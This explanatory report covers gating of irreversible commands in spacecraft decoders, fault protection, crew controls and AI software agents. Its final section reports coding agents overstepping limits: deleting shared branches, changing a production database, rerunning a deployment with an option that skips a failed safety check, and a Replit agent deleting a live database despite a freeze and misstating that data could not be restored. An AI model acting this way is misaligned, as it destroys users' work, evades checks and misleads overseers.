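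Dynex describes the pulse unit on its chip as accessible only from the ground, so a software fault cannot trigger its outputs. ECSS lets onboard software, as well as the ground, send requests to a pulse unit. Fault protection could then switch relays without waiting for Earth, but a faulty program could switch them too.

### Three ways to reduce the risk

The simplest protection is to restrict the direct route to functions that operators can reverse. If someone turns off the transmitter by mistake, another command can turn it back on. But a computer reset, like entry into safe mode, could end the mission during the burn to enter orbit, even though it is a temporary setback in cruise. ECSS forbids any telecommand that would lose the mission if it took effect at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration, with no exception for those that bypass software. Designers therefore have to either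 make sure the spacecraft can survive the reset or require a second command before the reset takes effect.

For irreversible functions, the arm step can be implemented in hardware. One output of the pulse unit closes a relay that powers the firing circuit, and another sends the firing pulse. If the firing pulse doesn't arrive in time, a hardware timer reopens the relay.

The second command cannot be sent during the arming pulse, because the pulse lasts less than two seconds and the MA28140 ignores new packets until it ends. Designers therefore need a latching relay or a similar circuit that stays armed after the pulse. They should also prevent a single packet from both arming and firing. The 2024 ECSS draft requires every pulse unit to accept packets of at least 12 instructions, so an operator could send both commands together with no chance to check between them.

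Ground software can reject such a packet, but a circuit outside the decoder would be a stronger safeguard. It could ignore any firing pulse in the first ten seconds after arming. It would also prevent firing if a decoder fault produced the arm and fire signals at once, as the chip on WIRE did. The ten-second delay is acceptable for releasing a solar panel but not for opening a parachute.

The third protection is to authenticate pulse commands in the decoder. If authentication happened only in the flight software, a forged pulse command would bypass it. When the MA28140's authentication unit is on, it checks every pulse command. An emergency key in read-only memory remains available even if the chip loses its normal key.

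The chip's signature has only 40 bits, far fewer than CCSDS now recommends. If an attacker kept guessing for 48 hours, the CCSDS worst case, the chance of forging a command would be about 1 in 100,000. A modern mission should use a longer signature, which the chip allows by supporting an external authentication unit.

Designers can also disable authentication on the MA28140 altogether. An attacker could then replay a recorded pulse command, which would be identical to a new one because expedited frames always carry the number zero, as do pulse packets in the 2016 ECSS format. Replaying a command to turn on a transmitter that is already on may do little harm, but an attacker could repeatedly reset the computer with a single recording.

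These measures do not protect against an authorized operator who chooses the wrong output. Designers can reduce that risk by spacing out the output addresses, if the hardware allows it. On a unit with 4,096 addresses and 64 connected outputs, an address chosen at random has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a connected output. The connected addresses should also differ from one another by several bits, like the arm and execute codes.

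### Irreversible functions that may need a direct route

ECSS requires mission-critical commands to have alternative routes that share no nodes or paths. The second route can still use software, because a spare computer with its own wiring may be enough. But if both computers run the same program, one software error could disable both routes.

Two conditions help identify the irreversible functions that need a hardware route. The mission must need the function before operators can expect to repair the software, and the function must be able to work without the software. Applying them to some common functions gives roughly this result:

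| Function | Direct route? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release the solar panels | Yes | The battery may run down before anyone can repair the software |
| Release a folded antenna | If contact depends on it | Without the antenna, operators may be unable to upload a repair |
| Eject a telescope cover | Usually not | The telescope can normally wait |
| Start the burn to enter orbit | Usually not | The spacecraft needs software to point the engine and time the burn |
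| Vent the tanks and disconnect the batteries at retirement | Often | If the computers have failed for good, the stored energy could later break up the spacecraft |

The orbit burn is urgent, and a spare computer that can take it over is much more useful than a direct command to open the engine valves. If nothing was controlling the spacecraft's direction, the direct command would do little good and could waste the propellant needed for a later attempt.

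Retirement commands are harder to protect. ECSS requires operators to be able to deactivate the spacecraft completely at the end of its life, which can include removing its stored power and fuel. A command that disconnects the batteries could end the mission if someone sent it early, and no software would be there to block it. The command should have its own arming relay, which should stay open until the mission is over, and an authentication key that operators do not use for routine work.

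## When must a spacecraft carry on despite a fault?

Operators can use hardware-decoded commands to rescue a spacecraft whose software has failed, but only if the spacecraft can wait for them. It cannot wait during a critical event, which is a mission phase that it must complete on time without help from the ground, such as braking into orbit around a planet. Fault protection, the onboard hardware and software that detects faults and responds to them automatically, normally responds to a serious fault by stopping what the spacecraft is doing. During a critical event, stopping can be worse than the fault.

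### Why stopping is usually safe

A spacecraft coasting between planets doesn't need its engine to stay on course, so if something goes wrong it can point its solar panels at the Sun and wait. It usually ends its stored command sequence, switches off non-essential equipment, and keeps its hardware safe and its radio link open, according to NASA's *Fault Protection*, a guide to the agency's design practice.

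This works well for Juno, a NASA probe that reached Jupiter in July 2016. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* reports that the probe put itself into safe mode four times after arriving. The first was on 18 October 2016, when a software monitor restarted the computer. Controllers brought Juno out of safe mode six days later, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Mission Exits Safe Mode, Performs Trim Maneuver*. The instruments were off during a close flyby of Jupiter, but the spacecraft was healthy.

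If the same response had shut down the engine early in Juno's arrival burn, the probe would have flown past Jupiter. Controllers could not have helped, because the burn lasted 35 minutes and radio signals took 48 minutes to reach Earth, as JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick into Planned Autopilot* (2016) explains. The burn was due to end 13 minutes before anyone on Earth could see that it had begun. A lander is even less able to pause after a fault, because it keeps falling whether or not its computer is working.

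### JPL's rules for both cases

By default, JPL requires fault protection to put a spacecraft into a sustainable safe state after a fault that threatens its health, safety or consumables. In that state, the spacecraft must be able to receive commands and send at least a plain radio signal.

A separate rule covers events that the mission needs and the ground cannot help with. Fault protection must try to complete these events on time, including by restoring any function they depend on. For some classes of project, JPL only recommends this rule, but it requires every project to design for computer restarts during critical events.

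JPL also expects a spacecraft to tolerate false alarms at all times. During a critical event, the spacecraft must be able to survive any fault response left switched on, even if a false alarm triggers that response. For example, if a faulty sensor can make the spacecraft change computers during a burn, it must still be able to complete the burn.

A spacecraft can reduce false alarms by responding only to threats. JPL distinguishes merely unexpected performance from unacceptable performance. An engine giving 3% less thrust than planned is unexpected, but the spacecraft can make up for it by burning longer. If the thrust is falling so fast that the spacecraft is starting to tumble, it has to respond.

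The fault protection therefore has to behave differently during critical events, and JPL wants the spacecraft's mode or activity to determine that behaviour directly. Changing one mode then changes all the responses together. If operators instead had to turn 30 responses on and off individually, they would have to send 30 commands before the event and another 30 afterwards, and could easily miss one. A restart halfway through the list could also leave the spacecraft in an untested mixture of settings.

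### Building the sequence

Suppose the imaginary Mars orbiter needs a 30-minute burn that slows it by 1,000 metres per second. Preparation starts days ahead, while operators still have time to fix problems. Lakdawalla (2016) listed the main steps before Juno's burn on 4 July. The team would open the engine cover and enable automatic engine restarts on 20 June, open the propellant valves on 27 June, pressurise the propulsion system on 28 June and turn off the science instruments on 29 June. The computer would begin the insertion sequence on 30 June.

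Opening the valves a week early removes a barrier for longer than necessary, but it lets operators discover a stuck valve while they can still respond. That seems worthwhile for a burn that cannot be delayed.

The orbiter's sequence begins by checking entry conditions such as pointing and propellant temperature. Each failed check needs a remedy, such as switching on a backup heater when the propellant line is cold, whereas the gate for a course correction could reject the burn. Designers also have to decide which conditions are serious enough to prevent the burn if the remedy fails, because for most of them a poor burn is better than none.

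Next, the spacecraft enters its critical mode, which switches off some responses and narrows others:

| Sign of trouble | Response in a cruise burn | Response in orbit insertion |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument is too hot | Enter safe mode | None, because the instruments are already off |
| Battery voltage drops | Stop and enter safe mode | Switch off non-essential equipment and keep burning |
| Thrust is slightly low | Stop and investigate | Burn for longer |
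| The engine stops | Leave it off | Restart it |
| Pointing drifts | Stop | Change to backup thrusters or sensors |
| The computer restarts | Cancel the burn | Resume the burn |

Leaving all the normal responses on would be dangerous even on a healthy spacecraft, because a false alarm could trigger one. If 30 monitors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm during the burn, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3%. With five monitors, it is about 0.5%.

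During the burn, the software regularly saves its progress, including the current step and the velocity change so far, in memory that survives a restart. Suppose the main computer fails after the orbiter has slowed by 400 metres per second, and the backup takes a minute to restart the engine. If the backup repeated the whole burn, the orbiter would slow by 1,400 metres per second and might hit the atmosphere. If it stopped at the originally planned time, the orbiter would end up about 33 metres per second short. The backup therefore has to read the saved progress, confirm which way the spacecraft is pointing, and burn until the accelerometers show that the total velocity change is right. A long interruption may also change the total needed, because the spacecraft has moved to a different point on its path.

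Checkpoints conflict with JPL's usual approach to repeated restarts, in which the computer uses less and less of its saved data. A bad checkpoint could keep crashing the computer, but discarding it would erase the record of the burn's progress. One solution is to keep several small copies with checksums, and a simple clock-based backup plan in case none of them is valid.

When the burn ends, the spacecraft closes its valves, turns towards Earth and returns to normal protection. Stopping is then safe, or at least much safer than during the burn.

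### Comparing the expected losses

Whether to continue depends on three probabilities. Let p be the probability that a reported fault is real, h the probability that continuing with a real fault loses the mission, and s the probability that stopping loses it. If continuing through a false alarm does no harm, continuing is better when:

p × h < s

Here is the calculation for the same alarm in two different burns, with made-up numbers:

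| | Cruise burn | Orbit insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Fault is real (p) | 20% | 20% |
| Continuing with a real fault loses the mission (h) | 50% | 50% |
| Stopping loses the mission (s) | 0.1% | 90% |
| **Expected loss if it continues** | 10% of the mission's value | 10% of the mission's value |
| **Expected loss if it stops** | 0.1% | 90% |
| **Better choice** | Stop | Continue |

Stopping is better when p exceeds s/h. In the cruise burn, that threshold is 0.2%, so even a doubtful alarm justifies stopping. In orbit insertion it is 180%, which p cannot reach, so continuing is better even if the fault is certainly real. Continuing would then carry a 50% chance of losing the mission, compared with 90% for stopping.

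The spacecraft may also be able to switch to backup equipment and then resume the burn. Suppose switching cures the fault but carries a 3% chance of losing the mission, whether or not the fault was real. For orbit insertion, that risk is lower than the 10% chance of loss from continuing on the suspect equipment. Switching would no longer be worthwhile if p fell below 6%, which is a good reason not to change computers at the first odd reading.

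Designers have to make these estimates before the event and turn them into thresholds and delays, since nobody will be available to judge the alarm. The estimates may be poor, but in this example s is 900 times higher in orbit insertion than in cruise, so the choice between stopping and continuing doesn't require an exact value of p. The choice depends more on h. If a fault is likely to blow up the engine, h may be close to 100%, and stopping becomes better once p exceeds 90%.

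The value of s also falls during the burn. Once the spacecraft has slowed enough for the planet to capture it, stopping early leaves it in a larger orbit than planned, which operators can usually correct later. A good design would therefore stop the burn more readily after that point.

### Cassini and Juno

NASA's Cassini probe reached Saturn on 1 July 2004 (30 June in the United States). Spaceflight Now reported that the spacecraft had to slow by about 1,400 miles per hour (630 metres per second) using an engine with only 100 pounds of thrust (445 newtons). The burn would take 96 minutes, and Cassini ran it from stored instructions (Harwood, 2004, *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn*).

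Signals from Saturn took 84 minutes to arrive, so controllers could only watch. Before the burn, ground stations picked up Cassini's carrier signal, a plain radio tone. CBS News reported that this was enough to confirm that the probe had survived its first crossing of Saturn's ring plane.

Cassini went into the burn with a known fault, a large leak in the regulator that controlled the flow of helium into its propulsion system. Engineers blamed the leak on debris that kept a valve from closing fully. Spaceflight Now reported that the debris may have come from an explosive device that fired shortly after launch. The helium pushes propellant into the engine, so too little pressure would starve the engine and too much could damage the system. Before launch, the project had waived protection against this failure because it seemed improbable. Engineers had to rewrite the onboard responses to both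 high and low pressure during the flight.

Engineers had also changed Cassini's early design because a brief power cut could have erased its memory. A spacecraft that regains power during a critical event but has lost the record of what it was doing may be no better off than one that stays off.

The critical sequence lasted until nine minutes after the planned end of the burn, which left time to turn towards Earth and close the engine's protective cover before the second ring crossing. Both steps could move later if the burn ran long, so a weak engine would not have caused the spacecraft to close the cover during the burn.

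Cassini and Juno both entered orbit, but this is only weak evidence that their restart plans would have worked, because a burn that goes well does not test them. Juno's next major burn was easier to postpone because the spacecraft was already in orbit and could continue observing Jupiter during a delay. In October 2016, managers postponed the burn to investigate two suspect valves, according to JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby*. The burn would have shortened Juno's orbit from 53.4 to 14 days.

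### Akatsuki's interrupted burn

Akatsuki, a probe built by the Japanese space agency JAXA, tried to enter orbit around Venus on 7 December 2010. Its engine was due to burn for 12 minutes. The probe needed a burn of at least 9 minutes and 20 seconds to be captured, according to The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update, a day after the failure to enter orbit*. The engine stopped after 2 minutes and 38 seconds.

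Lakdawalla (2010), in *Akatsuki update*, gives the sequence of events from JAXA's press briefing:

| Time into the burn | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 152 seconds | Fuel pressure and acceleration slowly fall |
| 152 seconds | Acceleration drops sharply and the probe tilts by 42 degrees |
| 158 seconds | The computer changes from steering with thrusters to steering with spinning wheels, and a propellant valve closes |
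| 375 seconds | The probe enters safe mode |

The engine stopped because the change in steering also closed the valve. This combination makes sense for most of a mission, since a spacecraft that has lost control of its direction should not keep firing its engine. For orbit insertion, though, designers have to look for every response that stops the engine, including those meant mainly for something else.

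Continuing the burn would probably not have put Akatsuki into orbit, and it could have made the tumbling worse or wasted propellant. JAXA later found that salt had formed in a valve and restricted the flow of fuel. The changing mixture burned too hot, and the engine turned out to be damaged beyond use.

Stopping left most of the fuel in the tanks. Akatsuki went into orbit around the Sun and met Venus again exactly five years later, when four small steering thrusters burned for 1,228 seconds and put it into orbit around the planet. Images from the far end of its new orbit were five to six times less sharp than planned, but the team still expected to achieve all its scientific goals. In the calculation above, a second chance like this lowers s, because stopping no longer means losing everything. Designers should be careful about counting on a second chance, since few probes could wait five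 years and then enter orbit using a different set of thrusters.

### A burn that could stop early

BepiColombo, a joint European and Japanese mission, had a better outcome when its burn stopped early at Mercury on 21 November 2026. The burn was due to last 37 minutes, but WinFuture's *BepiColombo meldet Probleme* (2026) reports that it ended after 28. The spacecraft had achieved about 77% of the planned velocity change and had gone into safe mode. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* attributes the problem to a software glitch.

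According to WinFuture, the attitude control software and the thruster controls were slightly out of step, which produced an unusually strong command. The spacecraft had discarded its transfer module in September, so this was the first use of that software configuration in flight. Restarting the engine might not have helped if the same mismatch had remained. ESA and the manufacturer, Airbus, are still investigating, and it is too early to judge whether the spacecraft should have tried to restart it.

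BepiColombo's insertion burn was cut short, but Mercury still captured the spacecraft, in an orbit that takes 75 hours instead of 58. Emily B (2026), in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*, reports that controllers can make up the difference in burns they had already planned. The mission had used nine planetary flybys and years of electric propulsion to arrive slowly. GeekRadar's *BepiColombo’s braking burn fell short. Its new orbit takes 17 hours longer* (2026) explains that Mercury would have held the spacecraft temporarily even without the burn.

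The slow approach reduced the harm that stopping would do, which may be a better protection than any clever response to a fault. If it cut s from 90% to 20% in the earlier example, stopping would be the better choice for any fault more than 40% likely to be real. Stopping could still harm the mission. Flight director Ignacio Tanco said that if BepiColombo had flown past Mercury, the propellant needed to return would have made a useful scientific orbit harder to reach.

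### Starting too early or staying too long

Critical mode is dangerous at any other time because it removes the responses that would normally stop a mistake. If the orbiter started its insertion burn during cruise, its fault protection would act to keep the engine running. Requiring two commands to start the event and checking the time both reduce this risk.

The orbiter could accept the sequence only within two hours before or after its predicted arrival. On a seven-month cruise, a stray start command at a random time would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of falling in that four-hour window. But a wrong clock could then block the real burn, so operators should check the clock against time on Earth beforehand and leave the window wide enough for late changes in the trajectory. The spacecraft needs similar protection against evidence for later steps that arrives at the wrong time, as happened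 with Mars Polar Lander's early touchdown signals.

The opposite danger is that normal protection stays off after the critical event. JPL lets operators lock a fault protection setting so that the spacecraft cannot change it. This is useful if a failed monitor keeps raising false alarms, but a response locked off for an orbit insertion will stay off until someone unlocks it. Temporary changes should therefore be part of the critical mode, with locks reserved for longer-lasting problems. JPL also requires telemetry to show every setting that the ground can change, so operators can check them after the event.

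A timer can end critical mode if the sequence gets stuck, but it has to allow for the slowest burn worth completing. At 80% thrust, the orbiter's 30-minute burn would take about 37.5 minutes, and a restart could add a couple more. A 45-minute limit would be safer than a 35-minute one, which would restore normal protection while the engine was still running. The low thrust could then trigger the shutdown that designers had tried to prevent.

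The spacecraft also has to clear old symptoms before it turns the normal responses back on. Otherwise, a pointing error from the middle of the burn could send it into safe mode ten minutes later. By then, safe mode would no longer threaten the mission's orbit, but it could disrupt the next burn. In September 2007, Cassini needed an 83.4-second course correction before it had fully recovered from safe mode. The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation* describes how controllers set up the burn with real-time commands because the usual background sequence wasn't running. Safe mode had also switched off the reaction wheels, so Cassini had to make both of its turns with thrusters.

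## How are crews protected from their own controls?

Astronauts can deal with faults that the fault protection wasn't programmed to handle, but they can also flip the wrong switch, or the right one at the wrong moment. Their commands from the cabin also skip the checks that ground software makes before an uplink, so designers put some of the barriers on the control panel.

The right barrier depends on the kind of error, even when two errors look identical from outside. In *Human Error Analysis for Human-Rated Space Systems*, Hobbs, O'Hara and colleagues distinguish a slip, such as hitting the wrong key, from a mistake, in which the person correctly carries out a wrong decision.

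### Covers, locks and paired buttons

A guarded switch has a hinged cover or a protective metal bar, and a lever-lock switch has a handle that must be pulled outwards before it will move. Both protect against accidental contact from hands, knees, tools and floating cables. The Apollo 11 astronauts found that the knob had broken off the circuit breaker that armed their ascent engine, which they needed to leave the Moon. A backpack had probably struck it. Buzz Aldrin pushed the breaker in with a felt-tip pen, and NASA fitted guards to the breakers on later flights.

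Crews also use equipment in ways that designers never planned. Hobbs and colleagues describe how astronauts on the International Space Station used a flexible hose near a window as a handhold. This damaged the hose and caused a slow air leak that took two weeks to find. An analysis that covered only the crew's official tasks would have missed this hazard.

Some actions have separate arm and fire buttons. The Space Shuttle's landing gear could not be raised again in flight, so the crew lowered it by pressing one button to arm it and another to release it. Two buttons can also be placed too far apart for one hand to reach both, so a single bump cannot press them. If they are too far apart for one person to reach, the action takes two people.

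NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces*, part of the agency's standards for crewed spacecraft, adds rules for the conditions in which crews operate controls. Astronauts wearing pressurised gloves must be able to tell controls apart by touch if they can't see them. Above 3 g, they must be able to operate controls without reaching, because acceleration pulls on the arm. In one study, maximum forward reach fell by 6% at 3 g, 18% at 4 g and 32% at 5 g. NASA also requires an explicit command to change between simulation, test and operational modes, which is relevant to Phobos 1 if a ground test sequence did disable that probe.

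The usual protections match different errors:

| Error | Useful protection | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bumps a switch | Cover or lever lock | A deliberate action at the wrong time |
| Someone presses a neighbouring button | Spacing, and a distinct shape or colour | Choosing the wrong function |
| Someone presses twice because nothing seems to happen | A quick response, and software that ignores the repeat | A repeat that arrives after the system has reset |
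| Someone acts too early | An interlock that checks the vehicle's state | A wrong sensor reading |
| Someone decides on the wrong action | A second person with separate information | A belief that both people share |

### From switches to screens

Stan Love, an astronaut who helped design the controls for NASA's Orion capsule, told Tingley (2022), in *NASA astronaut Stan Love on the digital-age Artemis cockpit*, that the Shuttle's cockpit had about 1,200 switches and circuit breakers. Orion has far fewer, although counts vary. Design News' *A Closer Look at NASA's Orion Glass Cockpit* (2015) listed 56 planned, Love estimated "maybe 30", and Plant Services' *Inside Lockheed Martin's Orion crew capsule* gives roughly 60 for Artemis II, its first crewed flight.

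Most of the other controls are now on screens. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which first carried astronauts in 2020, uses touchscreens. According to NASA's *Crew Systems*, Orion's crew works its three displays with keys around the screens' edges, a knob and a hand-held cursor device. The cursor device is beside the seat, where astronauts can use it under acceleration.

To send a command on Orion, an astronaut highlights an item on a diagram, such as a valve, presses a button to open a list of commands, then selects one and sends it. A stray touch is unlikely to complete all those steps. But if harmless and hazardous commands use the same steps, astronauts learn one routine for both, and menu items lack the distinct feel that sets a guarded switch apart from an ordinary one. NASA therefore requires the system to prompt for confirmation before completing a critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive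 command.

Orion's electronic procedures also queue commands for the crew and highlight the relevant telemetry. This should reduce slips, because the crew don't have to search for the right valve. It helps less when an astronaut has opened the wrong procedure, because the software will then present the wrong commands in sequence.

Orion has a backup set of switches that the crew can use to fly the capsule if a display or hand controller fails. The crew of Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026, tested manual flying early in the mission. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* describes a roughly 70-minute exercise in which pilot Victor Glover steered towards the rocket's spent upper stage from about 300 feet (90 metres) away. NASA's public description of the cockpit doesn't cover which switches have guards or separate arming steps.

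### NASA's rules on operator error

NASA's basic rule, *HR-33*, is that a crewed system must tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophic event. A human error analysis must verify this, and can also show that the system needs to tolerate two or more such actions. NASA (2023) moved the rule unchanged from an earlier document into a new technical standard for human-rating, the process of certifying that a spacecraft is safe enough for people.

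A companion rule requires this tolerance to survive any single system failure. A system designed to tolerate two inadvertent actions may drop to one after a failure, but never to none. NASA's *HR-34* applies this to a spacecraft with two control strings, each a complete set of equipment that can do the same job. While both work, one command may switch off either string. Once only one is left, switching it off should take two different commands. A fixed cover over a switch could not add protection in this way as spare capacity runs out.

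NASA's human-rating rules require that the crew be able to overrule automatic functions, such as an automated abort, provided that the change to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. Overriding a software function must take at least two independent actions. NASA suggests pressing two buttons within a set time, or confirming the override and then entering a verification code. Either method would stop most slips, but not a person acting on a wrong belief, because one person can perform both actions.

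### SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing to carry Virgin Galactic's passengers briefly into space. Its tail could rotate upwards by 60 degrees, into a position called the feather, to steady and slow the craft as it fell back into the atmosphere. Actuators moved the tail, and locks held it down during the climb.

On 31 October 2014, SpaceShipTwo broke up over California about 13 seconds after a carrier aircraft released it at about 46,400 feet (14 kilometres) for a test flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* reports that the copilot, Michael Alsbury, was due to unlock the feather, the craft's rotating tail, at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound), but unlocked it just after Mach 0.8. Near the speed of sound, the forces on the tail were greater than the actuators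 could resist, so the tail rotated without a command and the craft broke up. Alsbury died, and the pilot was seriously injured.

The feather's controls resembled an arm step followed by a two-person fire step. Smithsonian Magazine's *Co-Pilot's Error Caused Virgin Galactic Crash, Says NTSB* explains that the copilot unlocked the feather with one lever, and that both pilots then had to pull two more levers to raise it. Arming should make an action possible without starting it, but near the speed of sound the air could raise the unlocked tail even if nobody pulled the other two levers. Unlocking the feather at that speed was like arming a firing circuit whose last switch has already failed closed.

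The crew had a reason to unlock the feather during the climb, even though unlocking it too soon was dangerous. If the locks jammed, the craft would have to re-enter with its tail down, which was also dangerous. Unlocking early presumably gave the pilots a chance to discover a jam and cut the climb short.

Alsbury was an experienced test pilot, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error and Lapse in Safety Culture*, he was recalling his tasks under time pressure, with vibration and loads he had not recently experienced. The NTSB looked beyond his error and gave the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider and protect against the possibility that one human error could destroy the vehicle.

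NTSB investigator Catherine Wilson said Scaled Composites had never considered that a pilot might unlock SpaceShipTwo's feather before Mach 1.4, and so built in no safeguard against it (Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015)). Yet SpaceNews reported that Scaled's engineers and pilots knew, at least informally, that unlocking too early would be catastrophic. Board member Robert Sumwalt asked why a single-point human failure would be acceptable when nobody would accept a single-point failure in a mechanical system.

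The Federal Aviation Administration required permit holders to identify hazards from human error, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it waived this requirement for SpaceShipTwo.

An interlock that held the lever until Mach 1.4 would probably have prevented the accident. But a faulty speed reading could then have kept the tail locked down through re-entry, so the crew would have needed an override, perhaps a second lever under a cover. Alternatively, actuators strong enough to hold the tail at any speed would have made early unlocking harmless. That looks like the more robust fix because it doesn't depend on a sensor or the pilot, but it would probably have added weight.

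### Do confirmation steps work?

A confirmation prompt would probably not have saved SpaceShipTwo. Alsbury pulled the lever he meant to pull, and would very likely have answered yes.

Some of the best evidence on confirmation steps comes from hospitals, where doctors occasionally order a drug or test for the wrong patient. Jason Adelman and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2013 that covered about 4,000 clinicians and 900,000 ordering sessions. One group had to click to confirm the patient's identity, and another had to type in the patient's initials, sex and age. The researchers counted orders that a clinician soon cancelled and placed again for a different patient, which usually indicate a wrong-patient order. Compared with no extra step, clicking reduced the odds of such an error by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%.

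Confirmation therefore catches some slips, and catches more when it makes people look at the information again. Most errors still got past a confirmation that required only a click. The trial provides little evidence about mistakes, because a clinician who was sure a wrong order was right would have had no reason to cancel it. Astronauts are also fewer and more intensively trained than hospital staff, so the percentages may not apply to them.

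Warnings can fail partly because people see them repeatedly. In a 2015 experiment, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repeats, an effect called habituation. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Training someone to understand a warning may not prevent habituation, because it affects attention rather than knowledge. Habituation matters equally for people who approve the actions of software agents.

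These results favour using few prompts and making each one require some thought to answer. Before an engine burn, for example, the software could ask the astronaut to enter the duration again from the flight plan. Someone who had typed 400 seconds instead of 40 would then have a good chance of noticing the mistake, whereas "Are you sure?" is easy to answer without thinking.

Operators need new information to catch their mistakes. In its guidance on operator error, NASA suggests warning the operator what a command will do, for example that switching off a control string will end propulsion unless the other string is active. It also suggests that the software check that the other string is active before accepting the command. The check is the stronger protection because it still works if the astronaut has stopped reading the warnings.

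### The Soyuz fire of 1983

Requiring a second person can stop one person's mistake, but it takes time. On 26 September 1983, cosmonauts Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov were waiting for launch at Baikonur when fuel leaked from their Soyuz rocket and caught fire. An escape rocket above the capsule could pull them clear. The crew had no control for firing it, and the flames had burned through the cables that normally carried the command from the ground, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz T-10A* (2019).

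The only remaining way to send the command was by radio, which required four people. The Space Review's *Something goes boom in the night* describes the procedure. Two launch officials, Aleksey Shumilin and Aleksandr Soldatenkov, were watching the rocket through periscopes, and each had to speak the code word "Dnestr" into a telephone. Two officers sat in separate rooms about 30 kilometres from the pad, and each had to press a button on hearing the word. The command went out only if both presses came within five seconds. The second officer pressed the button one second before the limit.

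According to Drew Ex Machina, about ten seconds passed between the first sight of the fire and the command, and the escape system acted 1.2 seconds later. Evans (2013), in *'We Were Swearing!' Thirty Years Since Russia's Brush With Disaster*, also gives ten seconds for the delay before the command. The rocket collapsed and exploded three or four seconds after the capsule left, though Evans notes that some accounts give two. Both men survived accelerations of 14 to 17 g.

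Only part of the delay came from the two-person rule. Shumilin took about six seconds to decide to act, and he would have needed that time anyway. But if the second officer pressed his button about four seconds after Shumilin, a single button would have roughly doubled the crew's margin. If the second officer had been a little over a second slower, the window would have closed, probably with no time for another attempt.

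The accounts differ on some points. In a comment on the Drew Ex Machina article, the space historian James Oberg recalled meeting Shumilin in 1995 and hearing that Shumilin had run down a corridor to press the backup button himself.

### Why emergency controls get lighter guarding

Soviet designers had good reason to fear an accidental escape, because one in 1966 had set a rocket alight and killed at least one person on the pad. But protections against a false escape can slow a real one, so designers have to weigh the two risks.

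Suppose that one launch in 100 needs an escape, and that each operator has a 2% chance of responding too late. Suppose also that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the command by mistake, and that a mistaken escape kills the crew one time in 20. If the operators act independently, the risks per launch are roughly:

| Who can fire the escape rocket | Escape comes too late | False escape | Crew killed by either |
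|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two operators | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 71,000 |
| One operator | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Both together | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,500 |

Requiring both operators to act almost eliminates false escapes but still gives the crew the worst odds of survival. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the people on the pad and the cost of a lost rocket. However, the ranking changes only if false escapes are much more common or more deadly than assumed here, or if real emergencies are much rarer.

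NASA's crew interface rules require that the crew be able to start emergency responses by hand, independently of the displays, for example with a fixed button on a panel. An astronaut in a smoke-filled cabin then doesn't have to find the right page on a screen that may have failed. Distinctive colours and pictures also help, because people react to them faster than to written labels.

Escape rockets are a difficult case for these rules because firing one is an emergency response but also an irreversible command, which would normally need confirmation. The sensible compromise is to build the confirmation into the movement that fires the rocket. An Apollo commander could start a launch escape by twisting a hand controller anticlockwise, which was unlikely to happen if an elbow bumped the controller but took a trained commander only about a second.

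The crew is also exposed to an accidental firing of the escape rocket for only a short time. On Artemis II, Orion discarded its launch abort system, which includes the rocket, 3 minutes and 18 seconds after liftoff, according to NASA's *Into the Light* (2026). Until then, the crew needed to be able to use the system at once.

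## How do software agents gate irreversible actions now?

Software agents use confirmation prompts too, but the person at the prompt is usually approving an action that a program chose. A software agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. A language model reads the task and proposes an action, such as a command to delete a file. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. A gate is a check made after the model proposes an action and before the harness carries it out.

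Few actions by software agents are irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. Darwin AI's summary of the study, *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, puts the irreversible share at 0.8% of actions and gives an email to a customer as the example. About 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way.

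At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a long task takes about four that nobody can undo. The gate has to identify those four without constantly interrupting the other 496. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' tool use, and people can often restore an earlier version of their work there, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher in other fields.

### Deleted branches and a deleted database

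Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent tried to change the structure of a production database, which a live service depends on. A third ran a deployment command that failed a safety check, then reran it with an option that skips the check.

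In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. Lemkin wrote that he had told the agent to freeze all changes. The agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

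Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model, so nothing blocked the command when the model failed to follow that instruction. Separate databases would protect the live data even then, provided the agent cannot connect to the live database.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

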